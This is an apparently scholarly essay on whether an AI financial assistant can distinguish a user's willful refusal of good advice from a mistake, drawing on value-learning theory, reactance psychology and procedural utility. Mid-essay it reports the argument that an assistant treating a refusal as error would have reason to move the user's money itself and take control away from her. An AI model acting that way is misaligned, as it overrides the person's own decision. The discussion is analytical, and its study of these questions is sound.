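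*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to *structural* rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes, instead of *procedural* rationality, which concerns how she reasons. An economist can then ask what someone's attitudes would be if they were coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't settle Mara's case. She judges plan A better but picks plan B, and she could become coherent either by repaying the debt or by deciding that her independence is worth more than two units.

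Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid hidden preferences by defining welfare directly in terms of choice. An analyst using their method separates the objects a person chooses among from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect her choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare. A preference counts only if it holds under all ancillary conditions. The analyst may also discard choices the person made when she was less able to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision.

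Before the method can yield a result, the analyst has to decide whether the assistant's advice is an ancillary condition. If it is, Mara picks plan B under one condition and plan A under another, with her faculties intact each time, so the method cannot rank the two plans. If the advice is part of what she chooses, she consistently prefers refusing good advice to following it, and refusing is better for her by definition. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about corrected preferences in general: someone must decide what counts as full information or as an ancillary condition, and this cannot be determined from the preferences themselves.

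### What Mara would want if she knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a related idea in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). He suggested that a superintelligent machine acting on behalf of humanity should have the goal of doing what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, the man's volition is to have box B even though he decided on box A.

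We can apply the same idea to one person and a credit card. Knowing more would not change much, because Mara already accepts the figures. If she thought longer, she might find her pride childish, or she might conclude that people who let machines manage small matters end up letting them manage large ones. The result therefore depends mostly on the condition about being the people we wished we were. Extrapolation favors plan A if Mara would like to be less touchy, and plan B if she would like to be harder to push around.

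A wiser Mara might also want the debt repaid but still object to an assistant repaying it despite her refusal. Yudkowsky allowed for this by asking that our volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". But a designer still has to choose where the extrapolation starts and what counts as an improvement, and the present Mara can hardly check the result. Yudkowsky used *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her present self. If the assistant told Mara that a better version of her had agreed to plan A, she would probably pick plan B.

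### Three explanations of one refusal

Purification and extrapolation both require an observer to tell a person's mistakes from her wishes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot do this from behavior alone, however much of it they see.

They describe a person by a pair, (*p*, *R*), of a planner and a reward function. The rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the planner turns them into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair is *compatible* with someone's policy if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that a person with that planner and those rewards would do exactly what she does. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume he knows her entire policy.

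If the assistant recommends plan A and Mara picks plan B, that choice on its own is compatible with at least three pairs.

| Explanation | Reward for plan A | Reward for plan B | How her planner works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes B | 0 | 1 | Picks the plan with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, likes A | 0 | −1 | Picks the plan with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent, no reward | 0 | 0 | Picks plan B whatever the rewards |

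Her refusal is a preference under the first explanation and an error under the second. Under the third, she wants nothing at all and leaves her money idle without any aim. An assistant trying to help her would leave the money alone if the first explanation were true and repay the debt if the second were. If the third were true, it would have no reason to do either.

More observations would not remove the ambiguity. An assistant can expose Mara's defiance by recommending plan B only if its designers have given it a short list of explanations to choose from. Suppose it learns that she refuses plan A when it recommends that plan, and repays the debt when it recommends plan B or says nothing. The natural explanation is that she wants to be rid of the debt and rejects advice, but she could also be a perfectly rational person who likes repaying debts except when a machine tells her to. This second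 explanation is the preference reading of her choice, and it isn't absurd, since an economist would reach it by describing her options in Thoma's way.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 covers all such cases. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. The theorem's other half is that any planner that can produce a given policy does so for some reward function. The first half means that Mara's behavior rules out no reward function. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of harmless ambiguities, such as the fact that doubling every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged. This ambiguity matters because some of the possible reward functions rank plan A as better for Mara and others rank plan B as better.

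The potential damage is also large. The *regret* of a policy is the total reward that the best policy would have brought, minus the total reward that this policy brings:

Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(π, *R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for machines with corrupted reward signals. For any policy an AI follows on a person's behalf, there is a reward function she might have that makes the policy's regret at least half the greatest regret possible. In Mara's case, the greatest possible regret is 2, which occurs if the assistant chooses a plan worth −1 to her when the other is worth 1. Always repaying the debt risks a regret of 2, and so does always leaving the money idle. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no strategy can do better. The bound describes the worst case over every conceivable reward function, so assistants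 may do better in practice. But an assistant needs some basis other than Mara's behavior to expect that it will.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. This principle does not rule out the Mara who fails on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applying the planner to the rewards in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd explanations is among the simplest because it consists of the policy plus a few instructions: "do this whatever the rewards", "get 1 for doing this, and maximize", or "lose 1 for doing this, and minimize".

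Suppose Mara really does want to be rid of the debt and defies advice. Putting minus signs in front of both her rewards and her planner leaves her behavior the same, just as reversing both β and the utilities did, and makes the program only a few characters longer. So we cannot use simplicity to tell Mara from someone with exactly the opposite wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that sensible explanations are *more* complex than the odd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how biased a person is and in what circumstances. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking of a high but irrelevant number, and a full account would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible for explanations of a whole human life. It matters less for Mara, whose defiance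 fits into one short rule, but the minus signs are enough to stop Occam's razor from singling out the sensible explanation in her case.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation, because it runs about as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd explanations, but it would probably allow mixed explanations, in which Mara follows a fixed rule in some situations and maximizes reward in others. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone who already knew the true explanation could invent a language that expresses it in a single character.

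### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. These assumptions vary between cultures. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that rationality is itself a norm that differs between cultures. An AI needs normative assumptions too, and how it interprets a willful choice depends on which ones its designers give it.

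Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, habits save the effort of planning, and many biases are side effects of reasonable shortcuts. A learner that starts from this assumption predicts mistakes where thinking takes a lot of time or effort, and gives more weight to decisions people have thought over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

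Assuming that thinking takes effort would not be enough to rule out the anti-rational Mara, because finding the worst plan takes as much thought as finding the best. The learner must also assume that people use their limited thought to get what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and consider it a merit, since it treats people as rational while forgiving their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann are more skeptical. They point out that a bias may be efficient only in the environment where humans evolved, and that explaining a bias by its efficiency there assumes that our goals are roughly evolution's goals.

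An assistant that models people as resource-rational tends to classify a willful choice as a preference. Suppose it uses the Boltzmann formula with a β of 0.5 for Mara's snap decisions and 3 for decisions she has slept on, starts with a 99 percent probability that she prefers plan A, and does not consider defiance. After one snap refusal, it assigns a 97 percent probability to her preferring A. After one considered refusal instead, it assigns an 80 percent probability to her preferring B. The assistant therefore becomes more confident that Mara likes idle money when she defies it more carefully. It could still treat her defiance as an error if she were using a shortcut, such as a habit of ignoring pushy salesmen to avoid checking their offers, but Mara did check the figures.

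Learning people's biases from data requires a different assumption. Shah and colleagues' learner did best when it first practiced on tasks whose rewards it knew, so someone had to state what people wanted in those tasks. Suppose one practice task is a budgeting game in which Mara refuses good advice and loses points. If the designers say she wants points, the learner has to attribute her refusals to bad planning, and it will later treat her refusals of advice about real money as errors too. If she cared more about playing her own way than about the points, the designers were wrong, and further practice would not reveal their mistake.

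### Reasons, regrets and second thoughts

The assistant can ask Mara why she refuses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They propose to model a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Plan A is better by the standard of prudence, and plan B is better by the standard of independence. Mara may never have settled how much independence is worth to her, in which case no single reward function represents her. The assistant would learn more from her reasons than from another hundred refusals, and her reasons would help it guess what she will want in decisions that aren't about a credit card.

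But her answer is also behavior, since a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers everything a person does, including what she says. Mara could produce the same transcript by reporting her wishes truthfully or by having the opposite wishes and always misreporting them. To believe her, the assistant must assume that people mostly know their own reasons and give them honestly. That assumption is sensible, and it lets the assistant recognize a willful choice, because Mara will say that plan B costs her money and that she refuses to be managed. It can still fail, because people are partly blind to their own biases and their answers about their values can shift with the order of the questions.

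Looking inside someone's head might also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand could beat hers, and Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. She might want his money and trust the odds, or she might want to flatter him by losing and trust his confidence. These wishes are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it depends on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether itLeads her to call when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. Similarly, an observer could check whether Mara refuses in response to her bank balance or to the assistant's recommendation. But the observer would need a further assumption about which brain processes amount to wanting something.

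Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If the next interest charge makes Mara wish she had repaid the debt, the assistant could conclude that plan B was an error only by assuming that the later Mara is the better judge. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers picked free snacks for the following week. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, and nothing in their choices shows whether the hungry or the well-fed worker was right. Mara might likewise regret her debt when the bill comes and be proud of it when she tells a friend. Regret is also weak evidence against a willful choice, because she expected to be worse off when she made it. It would point to a mistake only if the choice turned out worse than she had foreseen.

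The assistant could also check whether Mara's choice changes when she gets new information. This test is good at detecting ignorance, but it assumes that the assistant can tell informing someone from pressuring her. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about what was rational, and an observer could call that either learning or giving in. Mara already accepts the figures, so correcting her doesn't change her choice, and the assistant would classify it as a settled preference. To discover that it is willful, the assistant would also have to change the source of the figures and see whether she repays the debt after reading them in a letter from her bank.

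All these methods divide Mara's behavior between what she wants and how well she pursues it. A planner-reward pair cannot represent the idea that a decision is hers to make, whatever its merits. In an appendix on manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann say an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. The definition has no neutral starting point, so an AI that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They also draw what they call a darker conclusion: the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. If the assistant classified Mara's refusal as an error, it would therefore have a reason to move the money itself. They add in a footnote that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", the second of which Mara would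 invoke.

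## Why do people defy good advice?

An assistant that cannot infer Mara's wishes from her behavior has to start from some assumptions about people, which sixty years of psychological research could inform. In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance to explain why people resist pressure, even when it pushes them toward something they would have liked anyway. Mara's refusals look like a typical example. The assistant has a reason to wait and ask again if her defiance is a mood that will pass by morning, but a reason to stop asking if she stands by it.

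### From a threatened freedom to a refusal

*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) breaks Brehm's theory into four steps. First, a person must believe she has a particular freedom, which means knowing about it and thinking she can use it. Mara believes her spare money is hers to spend or leave alone. If she had signed a contract letting the assistant pay her bills, she would not believe this, and advice about plan A would not threaten any freedom.

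Something then threatens the freedom by making it harder to exercise. Even friendly advice can do this, because urging plan A implicitly discourages plan B. The threat arouses reactance, which is stronger the more the person values the freedom.

In the last step she tries to restore the freedom. The direct way is to do what the adviser warned against, which researchers call a boomerang effect. She may also respond indirectly, by coming to like the threatened option more, belittling the adviser, denying that there is a problem, watching someone else misbehave, or exercising a related freedom. For example, Mara could repay the debt as advised and then ignore everything the assistant tells her about her phone contract.

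The indirect ways make it harder for an AI to learn what a person values. If being pushed makes plan B more attractive to Mara for an evening, she prefers it that evening, so choosing it then is not self-defeating. And if she refuses the phone contract out of annoyance at being pushed, the assistant will look for the cause in the wrong place.

Brehm thought people could react against an instruction to do what they already wanted to do. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) retells his example of Mr. Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons but occasionally putters in his workshop instead. One Sunday, Mrs. Smith tells him he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. Mr. Smith loses interest in golf and wants to putter. His case is the closest to Mara's in the reactance literature, although Brehm offered it as an illustration and not as data.

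Brehm found that reactance grew with the share of a person's freedom that was threatened and with the appeal of the forbidden option. It was also stronger when people thought a restriction was aimed at them personally, such as an order from a boss, than when it was impersonal, such as a shop running out of an ice cream flavor. Some people are more prone to reactance than others, and questionnaires can identify them. Attachment to the source doesn't necessarily reduce reactance, since Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that a brand's committed customers react more strongly against its pushy advertisements than other customers do.

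*Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites evidence that reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards. One explanation is that people put effort into resisting only while it could still work. An assistant that moved Mara's money might therefore anger her less than one that kept urging her to move it, but her silence would not mean that she had come to agree.

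### How researchers measure reactance

For decades nobody measured reactance. Brehm regarded it as a hypothetical state that researchers could only infer from its effects, and Reynolds-Tylus complains that they too often cited it when a persuasive message failed. Used that way, the theory is circular, because any refusal would count as evidence of reactance, which would then explain the refusal. This makes it as empty as the version of revealed preference in which whatever Mara picks must be best for her.

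In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen measured reactance separately from the defiance it was meant to explain. People rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, each from 0 to 4, and wrote down what they were thinking as they read it. Coders discarded the feelings and irrelevant thoughts, then counted the negative thoughts that remained. In two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, Dillard and Shen compared four models of reactance: anger, arguing back, both with separate effects, and a single blend of the two. The blend fitted best. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, also favored the blended model.

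Since this takes a lot of work, some researchers use rating scales for the thoughts as well. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, asked viewers whether their thoughts had been mostly unfavorable, negative or bad. It measured the threat separately, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". This separation is sensible because people can get annoyed by a message's grammar or font without feeling less free. *Pushing Reactance Theory*, a web experiment with 955 people, found that a two-step process, in which the threat comes before the reactance, explained the data better than the alternatives.

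*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies to estimate how much difference wording makes. Language that threatened people's freedom had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts −0.18. These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.21 means that wording accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in anger. If anger were the only link between wording and persuasion, their correlation would be 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05.

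Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and that results varied widely between experiments. Phrases such as "must" and "have to" made people feel threatened, but using more of them did not reliably make the reaction stronger. Persuasion here mostly means that people agreed with a message or said they intended to follow it, not that they followed it.

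The standard measure would detect Mara's defiance only if she were angry. She accepts the assistant's figures, so she may have nothing negative to write about the content of the advice. If she refuses calmly because she thinks people should run their own finances, she could score close to zero on both halves of the scale and still pick plan B every time. The measure is best at detecting angry defiance, which is the kind most likely to be a passing mood.

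### Defying an expert about granola bars

The best-known experiments on advice that backfires come from marketing. Fitzsimons and Lehmann told 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania that researchers were designing a new granola bar, and showed them four recipes. Recipe C tasted better than recipe B and had fewer calories, so nobody had a good reason to choose B. Recipe A was better than recipe D in the same way. The students imagined choosing a recipe, then read a recommendation for or against C or B from either a health magazine or someone who had taken part in a taste test at a shopping mall.

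| What the health magazine did | Share choosing C | Satisfaction with the decision (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended C | 71% | 8.8 |
| Advised against C | 93% | 4.7 |
| Recommended B | 87% | 6.2 |
| Advised against B | 71% | 8.1 |

When the magazine attacked the better bar, more students chose it than when the magazine praised it, but they were much less happy with the decision. The mall visitor's opinions made no significant difference, which suggests that students ignored the visitor but defied the magazine because they took it seriously. Mara's assistant is usually right about money, so she has good reason to take it seriously too.

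There were only about 16 students in each group, and they were choosing imaginary granola bars. The experiment also had no group that received no recommendation, so the table compares one piece of advice with another and cannot show what the students would have done if left alone. (Fitzsimons and Lehmann report a backlash against a control group elsewhere in their series of four experiments.)

A more basic difficulty is that Mara defies advice she believes is right, whereas the students could see that the magazine was wrong and C was better than B. Those who defied the advice ended up with the better bar, so their defiance may have been plain good sense, with some irritation added.

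### What people give up to stay in control

In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld used real money to test how people react to being controlled. They gave one participant, the agent, 120 points and let the agent pass some to another, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. When the minimum was 10 points, agents passed on an average of 23 if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it. Imposing the minimum made agents less generous, and principals lost more from this than they gained by forcing the least generous agents to pass on 10 points.

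The finding has not always replicated well. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) reran the low-minimum and medium-minimum versions three times, with 364 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original results, and the hidden costs they did find were mostly small.

Even the original result is a poor match for willful choice, because agents who punished the principal by passing on fewer points kept more for themselves. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* is a closer match. It used a game in which principal and agent had the same financial interests, and control still had hidden costs. Those costs were lower when an impersonal rule, set in advance, restricted every agent than when a principal restricted one agent in particular. Brehm had drawn the same contrast between the boss and the ice cream shop. Mara might accept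 a bank that sweeps every customer's spare cash into their debts, but still resent an assistant that does this only to her.

Two other experiments measured what people will give up to keep a decision for themselves. In "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let participants either make a decision themselves or hand it to a partner. Each participant named the least effort she would require from the partner before handing it over. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over must be equally attractive to her. Each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The researchers later offered her the same two gambles without any decision to keep or hand over, and asked what sure sum of money each was worth to her. Someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the gamble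 from handing over about 17 percent more highly, so they had demanded a premium to give up control.

In "The Control Premium" (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on themselves to answer a quiz question correctly or on a partner to answer a different one. Participants also estimated each person's chance of success, which helped the researchers distinguish a desire for control from overconfidence. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. They actually did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

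Participants in these two experiments gave up expected winnings to keep control while they were calm and under no pressure, so it is hard to dismiss the wish to decide for oneself as a flash of temper. However, a participant who bet on herself may not have noticed that the other bet was worth more, because the researchers worked out the difference afterwards by comparing answers from different parts of the experiment. Mara knows what she would give up, because the assistant showed her in advance.

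### When the adviser is a machine

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested how people respond when a chatbot corrects them. They asked 158 Americans to imagine that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eat better, sleep more or save money, but were about to do the opposite. Each participant told a chatbot about the plan in two such scenarios, one personal and one about society, such as whether to vote. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should and should not do. The polite version suggested an alternative and sometimes said that it respected their choice. The "verbal leakage" version seemed to let slip its disapproval and then corrected itself, for instance by starting to call a large television "less necessary".

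| Style | Anger (1–7) | Threat to freedom (1–7) | Said the advice had no effect on their intention | Said they would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 27% | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 40% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did best on all these measures, although some participants found it bland and a few found it patronizing. One participant who got the direct version described something very close to a willful choice. The message made them want to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Another participant made a comment that might have come from Mara: "it would annoy me enough to ignore its advice".

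Cox and colleagues put everyone whose intention had not changed into a single category, so the 52 percent for the direct chatbot includes people who were merely unmoved as well as people who defied it. Average anger was also well below the middle of the scale, even for the bluntest style. The chatbots differed in more than tone, because the researchers told the direct one that it need not give reasons, while the other two were free to. Some of the annoyance may have come from getting an order without an explanation.

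These results concern what people said they would do in a story. Cox and colleagues collected intentions in the participants' own words partly because people may behave differently in real situations. For example, someone who says she would watch television to spite an algorithm might go to bed instead.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) recorded choices instead of intentions, and its results count against reactance as a general explanation of ignored advice. In the study, 455 participants worked through eight invented financial problems about topics such as debt and retirement saving. They answered each problem, saw an AI adviser's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The AI advised about half of them on every problem. It told the others beforehand that it would advise only when its input seemed useful,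 and it gave them no advice on two of the middle problems. The researchers then counted how often people took its advice on the last two problems.

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skill highest, 38 percent of recommendations were successful when the AI always gave advice, compared with 53 percent when it had sometimes given none. Among everyone else, the success rate was slightly lower when the AI had sometimes given no advice, at 68 percent compared with 73. The self-described experts started out about equally receptive in both groups, but those who always got advice became less willing to take it during the session, even though it was always sound.

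Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether reactance explained the drop in acceptance and found no support for it. They had reason to suspect it, since the AI that always advised also contradicted people more often, and confident people may resent that most. But among the experts who always got advice, those the AI had contradicted more often were no less likely to accept its later recommendations. If anything, acceptance fell further among those it had contradicted less.

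The researchers think these people were tired of weighing the AI's opinion against their own. Experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes kept quiet, 2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale. But that relief explains only an estimated 2 or so percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The case against reactance isn't conclusive either. All three tests used the number of disagreements as a proxy for reactance, so they could miss it in people who feel managed by an adviser who keeps agreeing with them.

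Mara's assistant could also mistake weariness for defiance. Mara is good with figures, as were the people who stopped listening. Holding back some advice could help the assistant tell the two apart. If Mara is weary, she should be more open to the next recommendation after a break, but if she is defiant, she should balk again as soon as the advice resumes.

Withholding an answer also has drawbacks when people want one. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users were frustrated by chatbots that refused requests on safety grounds, but note that those studies did not examine whether people took the system's advice afterwards. The studies therefore don't show whether frustration with a refusal leads some users to do the forbidden thing out of spite, though it may well do so.

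People also object when a company removes a choice altogether. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o for most users, then restored it within days after an outcry. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest. Many writers mourned a companion or a working tool, but some treated the choice as a right, and one compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the writers were defending a model they liked, so they were not acting against their own interests. Still, the posts show people defending their freedom to choose in public and on principle.

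### A mood or a settled wish?

None of these experiments puts a participant in Mara's position, with good advice in front of her and her own money at stake.

| Experiment | Did someone advise or restrict the participants? | Was real money at stake? | Did resisting, or keeping control, leave them worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzsimons and Lehmann | Yes, with bad advice in the cases that backfired | No | No, they picked the better bar |
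| Falk and Kosfeld | Yes, a minimum payment | Yes | No, they kept more |
| Bartling, Fehr and Herz | No | Yes | Yes, on average |
| Owens, Grossman and Fackler | No | Yes | Yes, on average |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes, with sensible advice | No | Only in the story |

The claim that people will knowingly pay to spite a good adviser is an inference from two separate findings. Some participants gave up real money without defying anyone, and others defied sensible advice in imagined situations. The inference is reasonable, and most readers can probably think of an example from their own families, but these studies did not test it directly.

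There is even less evidence on whether defiance lasts. Reactance seems temporary, since half of the standard measure is anger and people calm down. But researchers usually take the measure right after the message, so we can't tell from it how long the feeling lasts. Some people are also prone to reactance across many situations, and participants in the control experiments paid a premium without any provocation. Still, someone can be stubborn all her life and wish she weren't, so a lasting disposition is not necessarily one she endorses.

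Schumpe and Leander offer a way to reconcile the two pictures. They regard reactance as behavior in pursuit of a goal, usually autonomy, and argue that an act can seem a *better* means to one goal because it damages another. Ice cream, for example, seems more of a treat the worse it is for a diet. Similarly, the interest on Mara's card may help make plan B feel like an act of independence, since refusing advice would prove little if it cost her nothing. If so, the assistant could make matters worse by reminding her of the interest. Schumpe and Leander mention a pilot study in which stressing the harm of a behavior deterred people who were only loosely committed to their goal but made highly committed people more willing to go ahead.

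Schumpe and Leander's remedy is to offer another route to the same goal. The assistant might ask Mara to draw up her own repayment plan, or give her the figures without a recommendation. If she then repaid the debt and was content, her wish to be in charge would have been genuine and lasting, and plan B only a way of expressing it. She could endorse that wish and still be glad to have dropped plan B. If she turned down every alternative, that would suggest she cared about this particular refusal. Much of their argument is theoretical, and their evidence comes largely from risky behavior and political protest, so applying it to a credit card is a guess.

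To test this, researchers could give people sound advice about their own money, in a neutral or bossy tone, and let them refuse it at a real cost. A week later, and again after the bill arrived, they would offer each person a chance to reverse the decision, without urging them to. They would also need to record how much each person expected the refusal to cost, so that they could set aside regrets about an unexpectedly large bill. None of the experiments described here followed up with participants this way, and nobody seems to have asked people who knowingly defied good advice whether they would do it again.

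## Can the wish to choose for oneself be counted as a preference?

Suppose someone does ask Mara, and she says she would refuse plan A again. Her wish to decide for herself then looks lasting, and an economist can make sense of it by counting it as one of her preferences. Her utility would depend on how she chose as well as on what she got:

U = u(outcome) + λ × (1 if she decided against steering, otherwise 0)

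The first term is the assistant's original score, which is 2 for plan A and 0 for plan B. Lambda (λ) is how much she values going against the assistant's advice. Suppose she values it at 3 units. When the assistant urges plan A, following the advice gives her 2 and refusing gives her 0 + 3 = 3, so plan B is her best choice and she makes no mistake by choosing it.

The bonus goes to whichever plan the assistant argues against, so the formula can handle the first step in the underground man's argument, that independence will not stay on any list of advantages. If the assistant switches to recommending plan B, the bonus moves to plan A. Plan A is then worth 5 to her and plan B is worth 0, so the same preference that led her to choose plan B now leads her to repay the debt.

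But on this explanation, as with the guise of the good, her choice no longer counts as self-defeating. If λ is 3, refusing was better for her, and if λ is 1, she would have taken the advice.

### Where the extra term comes from

Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He imagined a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host put him in it, but he doesn't want to be seen rushing for it, so he takes a worse one. Sen says the guest may still be maximizing if his preferences cover *comprehensive outcomes*, which include how the choice came about, as well as *culmination outcomes*, such as who ends up in which chair. Mara also cares about who chooses, but while the guest would like someone else to choose the good chair for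 him, she would enjoy being out of debt if nobody else had pushed her into it.

For Sen, λ could be a weight in Mara's decision without being a benefit to her, since he had long held that people may choose by something other than their own welfare. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) makes the stronger claim that good procedures make people better off. Frey, Benz and Stutzer define procedural utility as the well-being people gain from processes that support a positive sense of self by meeting their needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others. In their opening example, members of a university faculty agree with a decision, as Mara agrees about the two units, but resent not having been consulted.

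They also cite a study of litigants in American federal courts who had to accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial, in disputes over as much as $800,000. Litigants who thought the arbitration was fair were much more likely to accept, and their view of its fairness mattered more than the size of the award. This is good evidence that people care about procedures when a lot of money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about Mara, because wanting fair treatment is different from wanting to be left alone.

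In their account, the utility function includes both procedural utility and ordinary outcomes, and people can trade one for the other. A worker might accept lower pay at a firm whose procedures she likes. They warn that the two are not fully separable, because losing could make a fair procedure matter more or less. For example, an unfair trial matters more to people who lose, but a fair one leaves the loser with nobody else to blame. A survey of British workers found that having a say in pay decisions raised satisfaction with pay by the same amount for the well paid and the poorly paid, as would be expected if λ were constant.

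The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a different account in his 1991 lectures, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). He proposed that an act has *symbolic utility* when it stands for something a person values and takes on some of that value. He used this idea to explain why people risked death in duels to maintain their honor, or bear dire consequences to avoid losing face. Refusing plan A might stand for not being controlled by others. Nozick thought it hasty to call such motives irrational, since "a large part of the richness of our lives consists in symbolic meanings".

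His account of principles helps explain how a small decision can matter so much. Someone who adopts a rule against snacking makes each snack stand for all the later ones, and so counts their combined harm against it. If Mara's rule is that no machine runs her finances, and she values keeping control of each of her next thirty decisions at 0.1 units, letting a machine decide once would count as a loss of 3 units.

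Nozick would still have objected to a constant λ. What an act symbolizes depends on the other options and their payoffs, so he denied that anyone could represent it by adding a fixed amount to the act's consequences. Mara's refusal expresses her independence partly because plan A is better, and it would express very little if the two plans were equally good.

Nozick also held that symbolic utility does not shrink in proportion to probability. Suppose Mara's bank ignores customers' instructions half the time. A standard value learner would then count half of λ, or 1.5 units, for her refusal. To Mara, the refusal might mean nothing, or as much as one that is sure to work. Nozick therefore made symbolic utility a separate term in his theory of decision, alongside two ordinary measures of expected utility, and let each person weight the three.

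### If every choice is rational

The formula could easily be made to fit any behavior. If "decided against steering" can add to Mara's utility, then "chose on a Tuesday" can too. If she gets 1 unit for doing whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, all her behavior becomes optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational Mara, who simply likes plan B, was an example of this.

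Frey and colleagues concede that procedural utility is just another outcome if "outcome" means anything people value. They compare it to transaction costs, the costs of making a deal, which always existed but which economists had to name before they could explain some things they had overlooked. This defense is fair as long as the new category leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Traditional theory's predictions came from consistency conditions such as the weak axiom, and Pattanaik and Xu (2009) examine what happens to those conditions when a person's criteria can vary with the options on offer.

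One safeguard is to fix the list of features and λ before looking at the choices to be explained. With λ = 3 and Boltzmann noise at β = 1, the formula predicts how often Mara will pick plan B.

| What the assistant does | Plan A is better by 2 units | Plan A is better by 4 units |
|---|---|---|
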